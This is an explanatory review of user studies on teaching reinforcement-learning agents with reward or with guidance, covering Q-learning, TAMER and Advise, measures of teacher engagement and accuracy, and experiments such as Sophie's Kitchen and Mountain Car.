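# Training a reinforcement-learning agent by guidance or by reward: what user studies show about teachers' engagement and accuracy

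## How people teach a learning agent, and how engagement and accuracy are measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over the long run.

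Learning by trial and error takes many attempts, and some can cause damage. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave the example of a self-driving car, which should not have to crash into road barriers to learn. A person who understands the task can shorten the process by acting as a teacher, watching the agent and stepping in while it acts. The teacher can judge what the agent has just done or indicate what it should do next. That choice may affect how long people are willing to teach, how often their input is right, and whether they feel it makes any difference.

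### One learning step in numbers

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. At each step the learner accelerates left, accelerates right or coasts, and it loses one point per step until the car arrives. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, used this problem to study twenty human teachers. They divided the car's position and velocity into twenty ranges each, which makes 400 possible situations.

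Their learner used Q-learning, a method that stores a value for every pair of situation and action. The value, Q, is an estimate of all the reward still to come after that action, with later reward counting for less. After each step the learner corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward received and s′ the situation that follows. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Bignold and colleagues chose α = 0.25 and γ = 0.9.

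Suppose the car is rolling right, the learner accelerates right, and the stored value for that choice is −4. The step gives a reward of −1, and the best action in the next situation has a value of −2. The new estimate is −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8, which is 1.2 higher than the stored value. The learner moves the stored value a quarter of the way towards this estimate, to −3.7. The learner in this study usually chose the action with the highest value, but it had a 5% chance of picking at random, so that it kept trying alternatives.

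### Reward, guidance and the other inputs in use

A teacher's reward is a judgement of what the learner has just done. It can be a yes or no, a word of praise or a score, and teachers have given it by button, voice, gesture and brain signals. Many papers call it evaluative feedback or critique. Guidance, often called informative advice, is input about what the learner should do or attend to next. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes guidance about future actions from feedback on past ones.

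Najar and Chetouani found that researchers use "guidance" to mean any interactive teaching, input that steers the learner's exploration, or suggesting a small set of actions. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses the exploration sense. Even the narrowest sense, suggesting actions, covers different tasks for the teacher. In the kitchen simulation in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), the teacher pointed to an object and the learner picked among the actions that involved it. In the Mountain Car study, the teacher named the action itself, left or right. Because pointing to an object still leaves the learner to choose the action, a finding about one kind of guidance may not apply to the other.

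Teachers need less knowledge to give reward than to give guidance. Knox and Stone observed that a trainer will sometimes know that the agent did well or badly without knowing exactly why, which makes advice hard to give. But guidance can carry more information. Bignold and colleagues note that naming one of eight actions conveys three bits, while a yes or no conveys one. The gap is smaller in their own study, where each teacher had two keys for either form of input. Guidance still carries more information there, because "left" specifies the next action, while "no" rules out only one of three.

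Thomaz and Breazeal found that people also mix these categories, using the reward signal to steer upcoming actions as well as to judge past ones.

Both forms belong to a larger set of inputs. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define six in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. A rating scores a stretch of behaviour, in their case from 1 to 10. In a comparison, the teacher picks the better of two stretches. In a demonstration, the teacher supplies an example of good behaviour, and in a correction, the teacher improves on a flawed one. A description assigns a value to features of situations and actions, and a descriptive preference compares two such sets of features.

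Ratings and comparisons belong with reward because the teacher judges behaviour that has already happened. Comparisons are now by far the best known because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune language models. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that people often treat RLHF and learning from preferences as the same thing.

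Corrections fall between reward and guidance because they imply that the last action was wrong and also supply a better one. Current robot research often uses them. *BlenDAgger* (2026) analysed the experience of 14 non-experts who corrected a robot with a 3D mouse. Demonstrations differ from reward and guidance because the teacher has to carry out the task rather than only watch and respond.

### What the learner does with the input

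Designers choose separately what the person sends and how the learner uses it. Najar and Chetouani identify four points where input can enter: the reward, the stored values, the policy, and the choice of the current action. Either form of teaching can enter at several of these points. For example, a designer can give the learner a bonus reward for taking the action the person named, or treat the person's yes or no as direct evidence about the policy.

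Bignold and colleagues make this distinction too, but they use "evaluative" interchangeably with "reward-shaping" and "informative" with "policy-shaping". These pairings hold in their experiment but not in general. Treating the terms as synonyms can mislead, because when a learner does poorly on yes/no input, the cause may be the algorithm rather than the teacher's judgements.

Reward shaping is the simplest of the algorithms. The designer converts the teacher's input into a number and adds it to the reward from the environment:

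R′ = R + Rʰ

R is the environment's reward and Rʰ is the teacher's. In the Mountain Car study, a yes added 1 and a no subtracted 1, and Q-learning then ran as usual. In the step worked through above, a yes raises the reward from −1 to 0, so the new evidence becomes −1.8 and the stored value moves from −4 to −3.45. A no lowers the reward to −2, so the evidence becomes −3.8 and the value moves to −3.95. The action's value therefore rises even when the teacher objects. The objection only makes the rise smaller, which a teacher watching the screen could not see.

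A second difficulty is that the learner maximises its total reward, and praise adds to that total even when it doesn't advance the task. A teacher who said yes at every step of Mountain Car would cancel the penalty that makes it worthwhile to arrive quickly. *Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, reports a similar problem with reward shaping in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When feedback was infrequent or mistaken, the learner could get stuck in endless loops, and in Frogger the researchers had to keep the bonus for a "right" down to 1 to prevent this.

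Knox and Stone avoided the problem by leaving the environment's reward out altogether. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the teacher. At every time step the learner goes through the same short routine:

1. It reads whatever reward the teacher has given since the previous step.
2. If there was any, it subtracts its own prediction from the teacher's reward and uses the error to adjust its prediction model.
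3. It observes the new situation and predicts the teacher's reward for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction and waits for the next step.

Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for going right and 0.3 for going left. The learner goes right, and the teacher presses a key worth −1, so the error is −1.5. If the model corrects a fifth of that error, its prediction for going right drops to 0.2, and the learner will go left the next time it is in that situation. Knox and Stone could mostly do without random exploration because a teacher who punishes a bad action pushes the learner to try another one.

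TAMER treats a person's judgement of an action as a direct label and does not add up future rewards, because its designers assumed that the person has already thought about where the action leads. The learner ignores silence, since the teacher may have looked away or stopped because the result was satisfactory. It is clear which action the teacher meant when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second, so Knox and Stone added a procedure that spreads the credit over recent actions. Bignold and colleagues describe TAMER as adding a yes/no signal to the environment's reward, which fits later work in which Knox and Stone combined the two signals, but not the original method.

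Policy shaping treats the teacher's input as evidence about which action is right. The best-known version is Advise, the algorithm that Griffith and colleagues introduced. After an action the learner may receive a label, "right" or "wrong". Advise keeps a tally d for each action in each situation, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and it assumes that any single label is correct with probability C. The probability that the action is right is then

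Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Before any labels arrive, the action is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, each "right" label has probability C and each "wrong" label has probability 1 − C. If it is wrong, these probabilities swap. Opposite labels cancel out, so the result depends only on the difference d for a given C. The table gives some values.

| Labels received so far | C = 0.55 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.8 |
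|---|---|---|---|
| One more "wrong" than "right" (d = −1) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Equal numbers (d = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One more "right" (d = 1) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Two more "right" (d = 2) | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Three more "right" (d = 3) | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

When C is 0.5 the labels are coin flips, and no number of them moves the probability away from one half.

Advise then multiplies these probabilities by those the learner has derived from its own experience, and rescales the products to add up to 1. For example, a learner on its own might go left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. If the teacher has labelled left "wrong" once and right "right" once, and C is 0.8, the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the learner now goes right with a probability of about 0.73. In the full version, Griffith and colleagues also assume that each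 situation has only one best action, so praise for one action counts against the others.

They tested Advise with a simulated teacher, which let them set how often it gave feedback and how accurate that feedback was. On a scale where 0 is the unaided learner and 1 is the maximum possible reward, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man when the teacher labelled every action correctly, and reward shaping scored 0.54. In Frogger the scores were 0.45 and 0.11. When the teacher responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). The designer also has to estimate C, the teacher's accuracy. When C was 0.8 but the estimate was 0.55, Advise did about as well as learning without a teacher.

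Later papers sometimes misreport what Advise takes as input. Bignold and colleagues write that the human recommends actions for the agent to follow, and they cite the experiments of Griffith and colleagues as evidence that informative advice helps a learner more than evaluative advice. In the original paper, the input is a right/wrong label on an action the learner has already taken, which is reward in the terms used here. The experiments compare several ways of processing the same judgements, so they provide no evidence on whether people should judge or guide.

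### What each measure captures and misses

Every common measure of a teacher's engagement or accuracy also depends on the learner, the task or the instructions.

The simplest measure of engagement is the number of inputs, but an agent that improves sooner gives its teacher fewer chances to provide them. In Mountain Car, the teacher gets one opportunity per step, and the session ends when the car reaches the hilltop. A teacher who gives 40 inputs over 200 steps therefore has a higher count than one who gives 30 over 60, despite using a fifth of the opportunities rather than half. For this reason, Bignold and colleagues prefer to measure the share of opportunities used, which they call the interaction rate.

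That share depends heavily on what the experimenter asks for. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents* (2012), had students train TAMER agents to play Tetris. The instructions in the first experiment told students to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. The instructions in the second told them to press a key if they felt it necessary to reward or punish the agent, and the baseline rate of feedback fell, as the researchers had intended. Two studies with different wording can therefore report different levels of engagement even if their teachers are equally willing. The rate also doesn't show whether a teacher who presses nothing approves, is unsure or has stopped paying attention.

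Researchers can measure time spent per input or per session. Bignold and colleagues timed each input because a recommendation may take more effort than a yes or no. They also let people teach until they believed the car had learned or were tired of teaching it. A long session can therefore mean that the teacher was keen or that the agent learned slowly, and a short one can mean that the teacher got bored or that the agent learned quickly. Researchers have to record why people stopped teaching if they want to tell these cases apart.

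Studies usually measure accuracy as agreement with a known best policy. Mountain Car suits this measure because its best policy is simple. The car should accelerate in the direction it is already moving, or in either direction when it is standing still. Each of the teacher's inputs is then correct or incorrect, and accuracy is the share that are correct. Most tasks that people would want to teach have no known best policy to compare against.

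The score can mislead even when there is an answer key. The accuracy of yes/no input depends on how well the learner behaves. If the learner picks the best action 70% of the time, a teacher who says yes to everything scores 70% without watching. This is a practical problem because studies find that people reward more than they punish, a tendency known as positive bias. Late key presses can also cause errors, because the software may attach a correct judgement to the wrong action.

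Measuring accuracy as agreement with a single best policy can rank a worse teacher above a better one. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 volunteers label the actions in recorded Pac-Man games, and fed the labels to Advise with C set at 0.7. They also built an artificial teacher from one policy that always wins. It approved every action that matched this policy and rejected every action that did not, so its agreement with the policy was perfect. The human labels nevertheless produced better learners. Average scores on one board were 462 with human labels, 444 with the artificial teacher's and 426 with no teacher. On a second board they were 413, 372 and 354. The artificial teacher had rejected good moves because its own policy would have played differently. It also gave no labels in situations it had not met while learning, which may account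 for part of the gap.

Consistency differs from accuracy, though researchers often confuse the two. A consistent teacher gives the same input for the same behaviour in the same situation, and can be consistently wrong. Griffith and colleagues call C the consistency of feedback, but they define it as the chance that a label agrees with the best policy, which is a measure of accuracy. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again, whereas the Advise formula treats every label as independent. With C at 0.7, three repetitions of one misunderstanding make the learner 93% sure that the mistaken judgement is correct.

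Some researchers test how well the agent performs instead of judging each of the teacher's inputs. Knox and colleagues froze each agent after every 80 steps of training, had it play 20 games of Tetris, and counted the lines it cleared. This measure comes closest to what a teacher wants to know, and it requires only the game's score, not a list of correct inputs. However, it cannot distinguish good teaching from an algorithm that learns well despite poor teaching. Performance also need not change with the amount of input. In their study, more frequent feedback did not lead to better play.

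Other measures rely on what teachers report. Workload, the effort people feel they have made, is usually measured with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and perceived performance. *BlenDAgger* used a weighted version, in which each person's view of which demands matter most affects the total. Short, relaxed sessions produce little workload for the questionnaire to detect. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a study in which people physically guided a robot that was learning to carry a mug of coffee. Workload was generally low, perhaps because there was no time pressure, and the researchers concluded that they would need more strenuous tasks to find any effect. Finding no difference in workload in such a session is therefore weak evidence about an afternoon of teaching.

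Perceived usefulness is the teacher's belief that the learner follows the input and benefits from it. Bignold and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how well the agent followed their advice. They also asked how accurate people thought their own input had been, and whether they had spent too much time on teaching, too little or about the right amount. The rating of how well the agent followed advice partly reflects the design of the interface, because a learner told to go left visibly did so at once, whereas a yes or no only slightly changed a stored value. The question about time seems rather insensitive to differences in effort, since most people in both groups were content with the time they had spent, although one group had used nearly twice the share of its opportunities to give input.

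### What recent robot studies measure

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies, selected from 199 records published between 2020 and 2025. It also reports an experiment on the timing of feedback. In all 20 studies, real people gave feedback to a robot that was learning a task such as navigation or gripping. The inputs included ratings, preferences, corrections and demonstrations, and the reviewers found no format that researchers generally prefer.

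Eight of the 20 studies counted the inputs people gave, which makes quantity the most common measure of feedback. Two checked whether the feedback was correct, and one looked at its timing. Five measured workload, typically with the NASA-TLX, and five measured satisfaction, typically with a usability questionnaire.

These proportions probably overstate how often researchers in the field assess teachers, because the review included only studies that measured effects on the people as well as on the robot. The reviewers also searched only one database, and they acknowledge that they may have missed relevant papers because terminology in this area is unsettled. Even so, only two of the 20 studies that measured effects on teachers checked whether the teachers were right, so it is hard to say much about accuracy from recent robot research.

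Ten of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the reviewers list only five as large-scale. The participants in those five, however, did not represent the people who would eventually work with the robots.

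## Deciding whether to add guidance to a reward-only interface

The simplest interface lets a teacher give only reward. To add guidance, a designer has to build a second control, explain it, and slow the learner down enough for people to use it. Most of the evidence that this is worth doing comes from Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game that Thomaz and Breazeal used in two experiments in 2006. Players in the first experiment could only give reward, but most tried to use it to guide the learner. In the second, players also had a separate way to guide, and they finished training in fewer than half as many actions.

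### What players did when they could only reward

The learner in the game is Sophie, a simulated robot that has to bake a cake. It stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and the shelf holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. At each step it can turn left or right, pick up an object, put one down, or use the object it is holding on another. It has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) lists one correct sequence of 28 actions. The kitchen can be in about 10,000 different states. If Sophie makes a serious mistake, such as putting the eggs in the oven, it loses one point and the trial ends. The next trial starts with everything back on the shelf.

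Thomaz and Breazeal recruited 18 people, who rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. Their pay depended partly on how well Sophie could bake at the end. Players gave reward by dragging the mouse up to draw a green bar, worth up to 1, or down to draw a red one, worth as little as −1. The instructions told players that they could only give feedback and could not tell Sophie what to do. Starting the drag on an object attached the reward to that object, but the learner ignored the object and treated every reward as a judgement of its last action. Thomaz and Breazeal had included object rewards only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

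An object reward meant as feedback on a past action should concern the object Sophie used last. For 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object rewards did. Slow reactions might explain some of these, so Thomaz and Breazeal also looked for a case with only one sensible interpretation. The bowl and the tray sit empty on the shelf when a trial begins, and no correct step puts them back there, so a player who praises the empty bowl on the shelf is almost certainly suggesting that Sophie pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave rewards of this kind, which Thomaz and Breazeal call anticipatory because they concern an action the learner has not yet taken.

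The interviews mostly support this reading. Many players said they used object rewards to show Sophie what to use next, but others said they had not understood what an object reward meant to the agent. The instructions also described clicking an object as a way to tell Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", which comes close to inviting people to point. Fifteen out of 18 is therefore probably too high an estimate for an interface with a plain reward button.

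The learner could not interpret these hints, and they could reinforce mistakes. Suppose Sophie has just put the empty bowl back on the shelf by mistake, and the player gives the bowl a full green bar, meaning "pick it up again". Q-learning credits the reward to putting the bowl down. With the learning rate of 0.3 that Thomaz and Breazeal used, the stored value of that mistake rises by about 0.3, and the value of picking the bowl up does not change. The next time Sophie holds the bowl at the shelf, Sophie is more likely to put it down.

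Players gave 0.77 rewards per action on average. The rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and Breazeal had expected it to fall. In the interviews, players said they had given more reward once they realised it was helping. They used object rewards less as training went on. Many tried them early and stopped because they did not seem to work, and an object reward in fact had no more effect than any other reward. Thirteen players completed the task, one failed, and a software error interrupted the other four.

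### What happened when players could also guide

For the second experiment, Thomaz and Breazeal removed object rewards and assigned the right mouse button to guidance. The learner now repeated this routine:

1. It waits 1.5 seconds, during which the player can right-click an object.
2. If the player has clicked one, it picks at random among the available actions that involve that object. Otherwise it chooses by its stored values, as before.
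3. It carries out the action and leaves a short delay for a reward.
4. It updates the stored value of the action with Q-learning.

Guidance in this design affects which action the learner tries, but the player still has to reward the result. How far a click narrows the choice of actions depends on the situation. If Sophie is at the shelf with nothing in its hands, a click on the bowl leaves only one action, picking it up. If Sophie is already holding the bowl, the same click lets Sophie either put the bowl down or use it on something else. Players cannot guide Sophie to turn, because clicks on the table, shelf or oven have no effect.

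Thomaz first tested the design herself, as an expert, on a shortened version of the task. She trained ten agents with reward only and ten with both reward and guidance, rewarding every action in both conditions. Thomaz and Breazeal then compared 17 ordinary players who could only give rewards with 11 who could also give guidance. The table shows the averages Thomaz reports.

| Average per training session | Expert, reward only | Expert, with guidance | Players, reward only | Players, with guidance |
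|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 152 | 93 | 816 | 368 |
| Failed trials | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed trials before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different situations visited | 44 | 26 | 124 | 63 |

All of these differences were statistically significant in one-sided tests for improvement. The guided players' agents also spent 72% of their time in situations on a reasonably short route to a cake, compared with 60% for the other agents.

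The expert's results show how much guidance can help someone who knows the system thoroughly. The ordinary players' results matter more to anyone who has to recruit teachers, but they are harder to interpret, partly because players chose when to stop. Subtracting the failed trials from the total leaves roughly ten successful trials per player in the reward-only group and three in the guided group, compared with about two for the expert in both conditions. Players without guidance evidently kept training long after the first cake, perhaps because they were not yet convinced that Sophie could bake one alone. Some of the gap in total actions therefore reflects how long people chose to continue. The number of failures before the first success doesn't depend on when players stopped, and it was 41% lower with guidance.

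The two groups differed in more than guidance. Thomaz recruited the guided players later and did not assign people to groups at random. The guided players had an extra 1.5 seconds to think before every action. According to the appendix of her thesis, they also read a shorter instruction sheet, which said that they could give feedback after Sophie acted. And because they had no object rewards, they had less opportunity to give hints that rewarded the wrong action. Removing object rewards might have produced part of the improvement even without guidance. A reward-only group with the same pause and instructions would have separated these effects. The comparison is also no evidence that guidance could replace reward, since the guided players still gave reward.

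The size of the reward-only group is also in some doubt. Thomaz gives its average number of failed trials as 18.89, but 17 whole numbers cannot have that average, since 321 failures would give 18.88 and 322 would give 18.94. Most of the group's other averages do not fit 17 players either, although all of them would fit 27.

Guidance cut the number of actions by more than half, but it probably saved a smaller share of the teacher's time, about a quarter by a rough estimate. Thomaz puts a session with the first version of the game at about 30 minutes, or 2.2 seconds for each of 816 actions. At the same rate plus a 1.5-second pause per action, the 368 actions with guidance would take about 23 minutes.

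Thomaz suggested that reaching the first success sooner might make teachers feel they were making progress and keep them engaged longer. The comparison covers only trials, actions, failures and situations visited, so it does not test this.

### Later attempts with other learners and a physical robot

Reward and guidance together did much worse when Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen and tested it on 40 people. Only five of them (12.5%) managed to teach the whole task, even though each had three sessions of up to 25 minutes. The new version also included the gaze and undo responses that Thomaz and Breazeal had since added to make Sophie easier to teach.

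Senft and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their participants knew less about machine learning, rating their familiarity at 1.8 out of 5, and many did not reward correct actions consistently. The learner also worked differently. It always took the action with the highest stored value and did not pass value back from later steps to earlier ones, so finishing a cake did not strengthen the steps that had led to it. One of the researchers, following an optimal strategy, succeeded in all five attempts, so the inputs were sufficient for someone who used them well. The experiment had no reward-only group, so guidance may still have helped, but it was clearly not enough to make the interface usable for most people.

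Pointing at objects may be part of the difficulty. Some participants clicked on an object that Sophie could only use after two actions, expecting Sophie to work out the steps in between. The same 40 people also taught a version in which Sophie indicated its next action and they could replace it with any other. Thirty-eight of them preferred this version, and half of all participants mentioned control or commands in explaining their choice. In the first system each person used, average workload on the NASA-TLX was 12.9 with reward and object guidance and 9.0 with full control. A designer who adds guidance therefore also has to decide how much of the next action the guidance should determine.

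The contrast between the two Sophie studies also shows how much results can depend on who is teaching. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* recommends testing algorithms' assumptions about human feedback with diverse groups of people.

Suay (2016) reports the first test of the method on a physical robot, a study he and Sonia Chernova had published in 2011. Nao, a small humanoid robot, had to photograph magnetic objects on a table, pick them up and sort them into two cups. The teacher watched through a webcam and could right-click one of five regions of the image to narrow the robot's choice of actions, which always left at least two. All reward came from the teacher. In the easier version, the robot classified each object as plain or patterned, which made 360 possible situations. In the harder version, it described each object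 by four image measurements, so two objects of the same kind could have different descriptions. This version had 6,480 possible situations.

| Average of three runs | 360 situations, reward only | 360 situations, with guidance | 6,480 situations, reward only | 6,480 situations, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 135 | 82 | 367 | 201 |
| Minutes | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |
| Different situations visited | 22 | 11 | 69 | 43 |

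Guidance helped in both versions. Suay concludes that it helps more as the number of possible situations grows, but this depends on the measure. Guidance cut training time by 22% in the smaller version and 44% in the larger one, and it cut the number of actions by 39% and 45%. However, it cut the number of situations visited by nearly half in the smaller version and by 38% in the larger one. With only two sizes and three runs of each combination, these differences could easily be due to chance.

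Suay did all the teaching himself, after many practice trials, and followed a fixed rule about when to reward and guide. The experiment therefore shows that an expert can save time with guidance on a real robot, as Thomaz did in simulation. It provides no evidence about how ordinary people would use guidance.

A later study in Suay's thesis tested 31 people other than the researchers, six of whom described themselves as robotics experts. They had ten minutes to teach the Nao to clear small moving toys from a table with reward and guidance, and they also tried two other teaching methods. The best policy they taught with reward and guidance chose the correct action in only about 22% of situations. Many people saw no improvement until the end of the session, and some stopped giving rewards or changed their strategy to get a better response. Their satisfaction with the robot was almost unrelated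 to how well it had learned (a correlation of 0.16). The researchers could teach the task within the ten minutes. As in the study by Senft and colleagues, nobody taught with reward alone, so the poor results may come from slow learning and a short session rather than from the guidance.

### Two inputs at the same time

Sophie's routine takes guidance before an action and reward after it. A robot that moves continuously may not pause long enough to keep the two separate. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, studied what happens when people have to give both at once. They programmed the right arm of a simulated Nao to bend and straighten, and the learner had to make the left arm follow. Thirteen people wore an armband that measured muscle activity. They flexed their wrist when the robot's right arm bent and relaxed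 it when the arm straightened, which gave the learner a continuous control signal. With the other hand, they could press a key to reward or punish the learner.

Each person gave control signals alone, reward alone, and both together, in random order. Mathewson and Pilarski found no significant difference in how well the learner performed, how closely the muscle signal matched the ideal one, or how much reward people gave, though people tended to give less reward when they also had to control the arm. Reward also dropped noticeably whenever the robot's arm moved, because people turned their attention to the movement and their own wrist. Some people got worse results when they did both, and several said it was hard to concentrate on the two tasks.

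Mathewson and Pilarski conclude that people can give reward without making their control signals worse. The experiment could have missed a moderate loss of quality, because it had 13 participants and the task was easy enough for the learner to succeed in every condition. Steady muscle control is also more demanding than an occasional click on a bowl. Still, people gave less reward during movement, which is a reason to keep Sophie's pauses where the task allows them. A learner that ignores the absence of reward learns nothing from a teacher who is busy with the other input.

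A designer who wants to avoid a second input can try changing the learner first. Chuang, Zhang and Ma (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, had people teach Q-learners with reward and punishment. People taught fairly efficiently when the learner had a small discount factor and a large learning rate. With these settings, a reward serves mainly as feedback on the action just taken, and a single reward makes a large difference. This may make ordinary reward more effective, but it would make a misplaced hint more damaging, because the learner would raise the value of the wrong action by more.

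### Signs in the log that teachers are trying to guide

Guidance is most likely to be worth adding when teachers are already trying to give it, and a designer can check this in a short pilot with reward alone. The designer needs to log the time of every reward, the learner's situation and last action, and any object the teacher selected, all of which Thomaz and Breazeal recorded. If teachers can select objects, the simplest check is to measure how many of the object rewards are for the object the learner used last. A low share suggests that teachers are giving hints, although late rewards can also lower it.

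Praise is stronger evidence when it cannot refer to the past, as with the empty bowl on the shelf. The designer has to find an equivalent in their own task. For a robot that sorts objects, it might be praise for an object the robot has not yet touched. With a plain reward button, it can be praise at the start of a trial, before the learner has done anything, provided that enough time has passed to rule out late praise for the previous trial.

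It is best to examine the beginning of the session separately. Players in Sophie's Kitchen gave most of their object rewards early and stopped when nothing happened, so an average over the whole session can hide these early attempts to guide the agent. Teachers may still want to give guidance after they stop trying.

Praise for a plainly wrong action is harder to interpret. It may be a hint about the next step, a late response to an earlier one, or encouragement, since people also reward learners to motivate them. Teachers can often say which they meant, even though the log doesn't show it. Replaying a few such moments after the session and asking what each reward was for would take only minutes. Thomaz and Breazeal first learned from their interviews why so many object rewards had seemed to be about the wrong object.

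## Choosing between reward alone and guidance alone

An interface with only two buttons or a few spoken words can't easily accept both judgements and instructions, so its designer needs to know how well people teach with each alone. Sophie's Kitchen provides little evidence on this, because the players who guided Sophie also gave reward. The most direct comparison is the Mountain Car experiment by Bignold and colleagues, in which ten people could only judge the learner and ten others could only tell it what to do next. The people who gave guidance were right far more often, possibly because a delay is less likely to make an instruction wrong than a judgement.

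### What the twenty students did

All twenty teachers were university students with no experience of machine learning. Each had a five-minute introduction to the car, its controls and the solution, which was to rock the car back and forth. Bignold and colleagues included the solution so that the students could concentrate on teaching instead of working it out.

At each step the student had half a second to respond, and could lengthen or shorten this window by 25%. A coloured box on the car marked the action the learner had chosen. Students in the reward group pressed one key to approve of the last action and another to disapprove. Students in the guidance group pressed a key for left or right, and the learner always obeyed. If a student in either group did nothing, the learner carried on as usual. Each student taught for only one learning episode, so that nobody became too familiar with the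 task.

The guidance group gave input on more than twice as many steps as the reward group and took nearly twice the share of its opportunities to do so. Its input was nearly twice as accurate, with much less variation between people. Students in the guidance group were more confident in their accuracy and rated the car higher for following their advice. Most people in both groups were content with the time they had spent, which is unsurprising since they could stop whenever they liked.

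### Which differences hold up

Bignold and colleagues report six t-tests. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the form of input had no effect.

| Measure | Higher group | t | p | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the task before teaching (self-rated) | Reward | 2.06 | 0.054 | No |
| Understanding of the task after teaching (self-rated) | No clear difference | 0.39 | 0.70 | No |
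| How well the learner followed advice (rated by students) | Guidance | 1.66 | 0.1146 | No |
| Number of steps with input | Guidance | 2.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| Share of opportunities used | Guidance | 1.68 | 0.11 | No |
| Accuracy of input | Guidance | 14.58 | 0.00000000002 | Yes |

Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Bignold and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1146, which they justify by the small number of participants. This is exactly the p-value for how well the learner followed advice, so they almost certainly chose the threshold after seeing the results. It is also lenient. If the form of input made no difference, six independent tests at this threshold would produce at least one false positive about half the time.

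At a significance threshold of 0.05, only the differences in accuracy and in the number of steps with input are significant. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, a common correction for running several at once, leaves only the difference in accuracy significant. The other differences may still be real. The gap in the share of opportunities used was large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but a study would need roughly thirty people per group to detect it four times out of five.

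Surprisingly, the ratings of how well the learner followed advice did not differ more clearly, even though only the guided car visibly did what it was told. Ten people per group may be too few to detect the difference.

The claim that people were willing to give guidance for longer also needs care. Bignold and colleagues timed each input but report no durations, so the evidence is the number of steps on which people gave input. That number was more than twice as high in the guidance group as in the reward group, while the share of steps with input was slightly less than twice as high, so the guidance group's sessions were probably at least as long.

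All of these figures come from very little teaching. The students gave input on an average of 9.15 steps each, or 183 in total. The guidance group accounted for more than two-thirds of these, so the ten students in the reward group made at most about 60 judgements, or roughly six each. For a student who made six judgements, one mistaken key press would change accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

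Even so, the difference in accuracy is too large to dismiss. Guidance can't have been more than 100% accurate, so if it was nearly twice as accurate as reward, reward was right at most a little more than half of the time. Pressing yes and no at random would be about as accurate, and an algorithm such as Advise could learn almost nothing from such labels. The students had just heard the solution, so they can hardly have been guessing. More likely, many of their judgements were correct but were applied to the wrong action.

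### Why delay hurts reward more than guidance

Bignold and colleagues suggest that this is what happened. A teacher needs time to see what the car is doing, decide and press a key. If the answer comes too late, the software applies it to the step after the one the teacher meant. A late "left" is usually still correct, because the car should keep accelerating in one direction for many steps. But a late "no" is applied to an action the teacher has not judged, which is probably a different one if the learner is untrained.

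A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a teacher's judgement is always correct but always arrives one step late, and that the learner picks among its three actions at random. There are two ways for the late answer to be right by luck:

1. The teacher saw the best action and says yes, and the next action is also the best one. The probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
2. The teacher saw a wrong action and says no, and the next action is also wrong. The probability is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

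The teacher therefore scores 5/9, or about 56%, without making any errors of judgement. Suppose a second teacher gives guidance, also one step late, and the best direction changes every 20 steps. Only the one answer in 20 that arrives just after a change is wrong, so this teacher scores 95%. That is 1.7 times the first teacher's score, close to the "nearly twice" that Bignold and colleagues observed.

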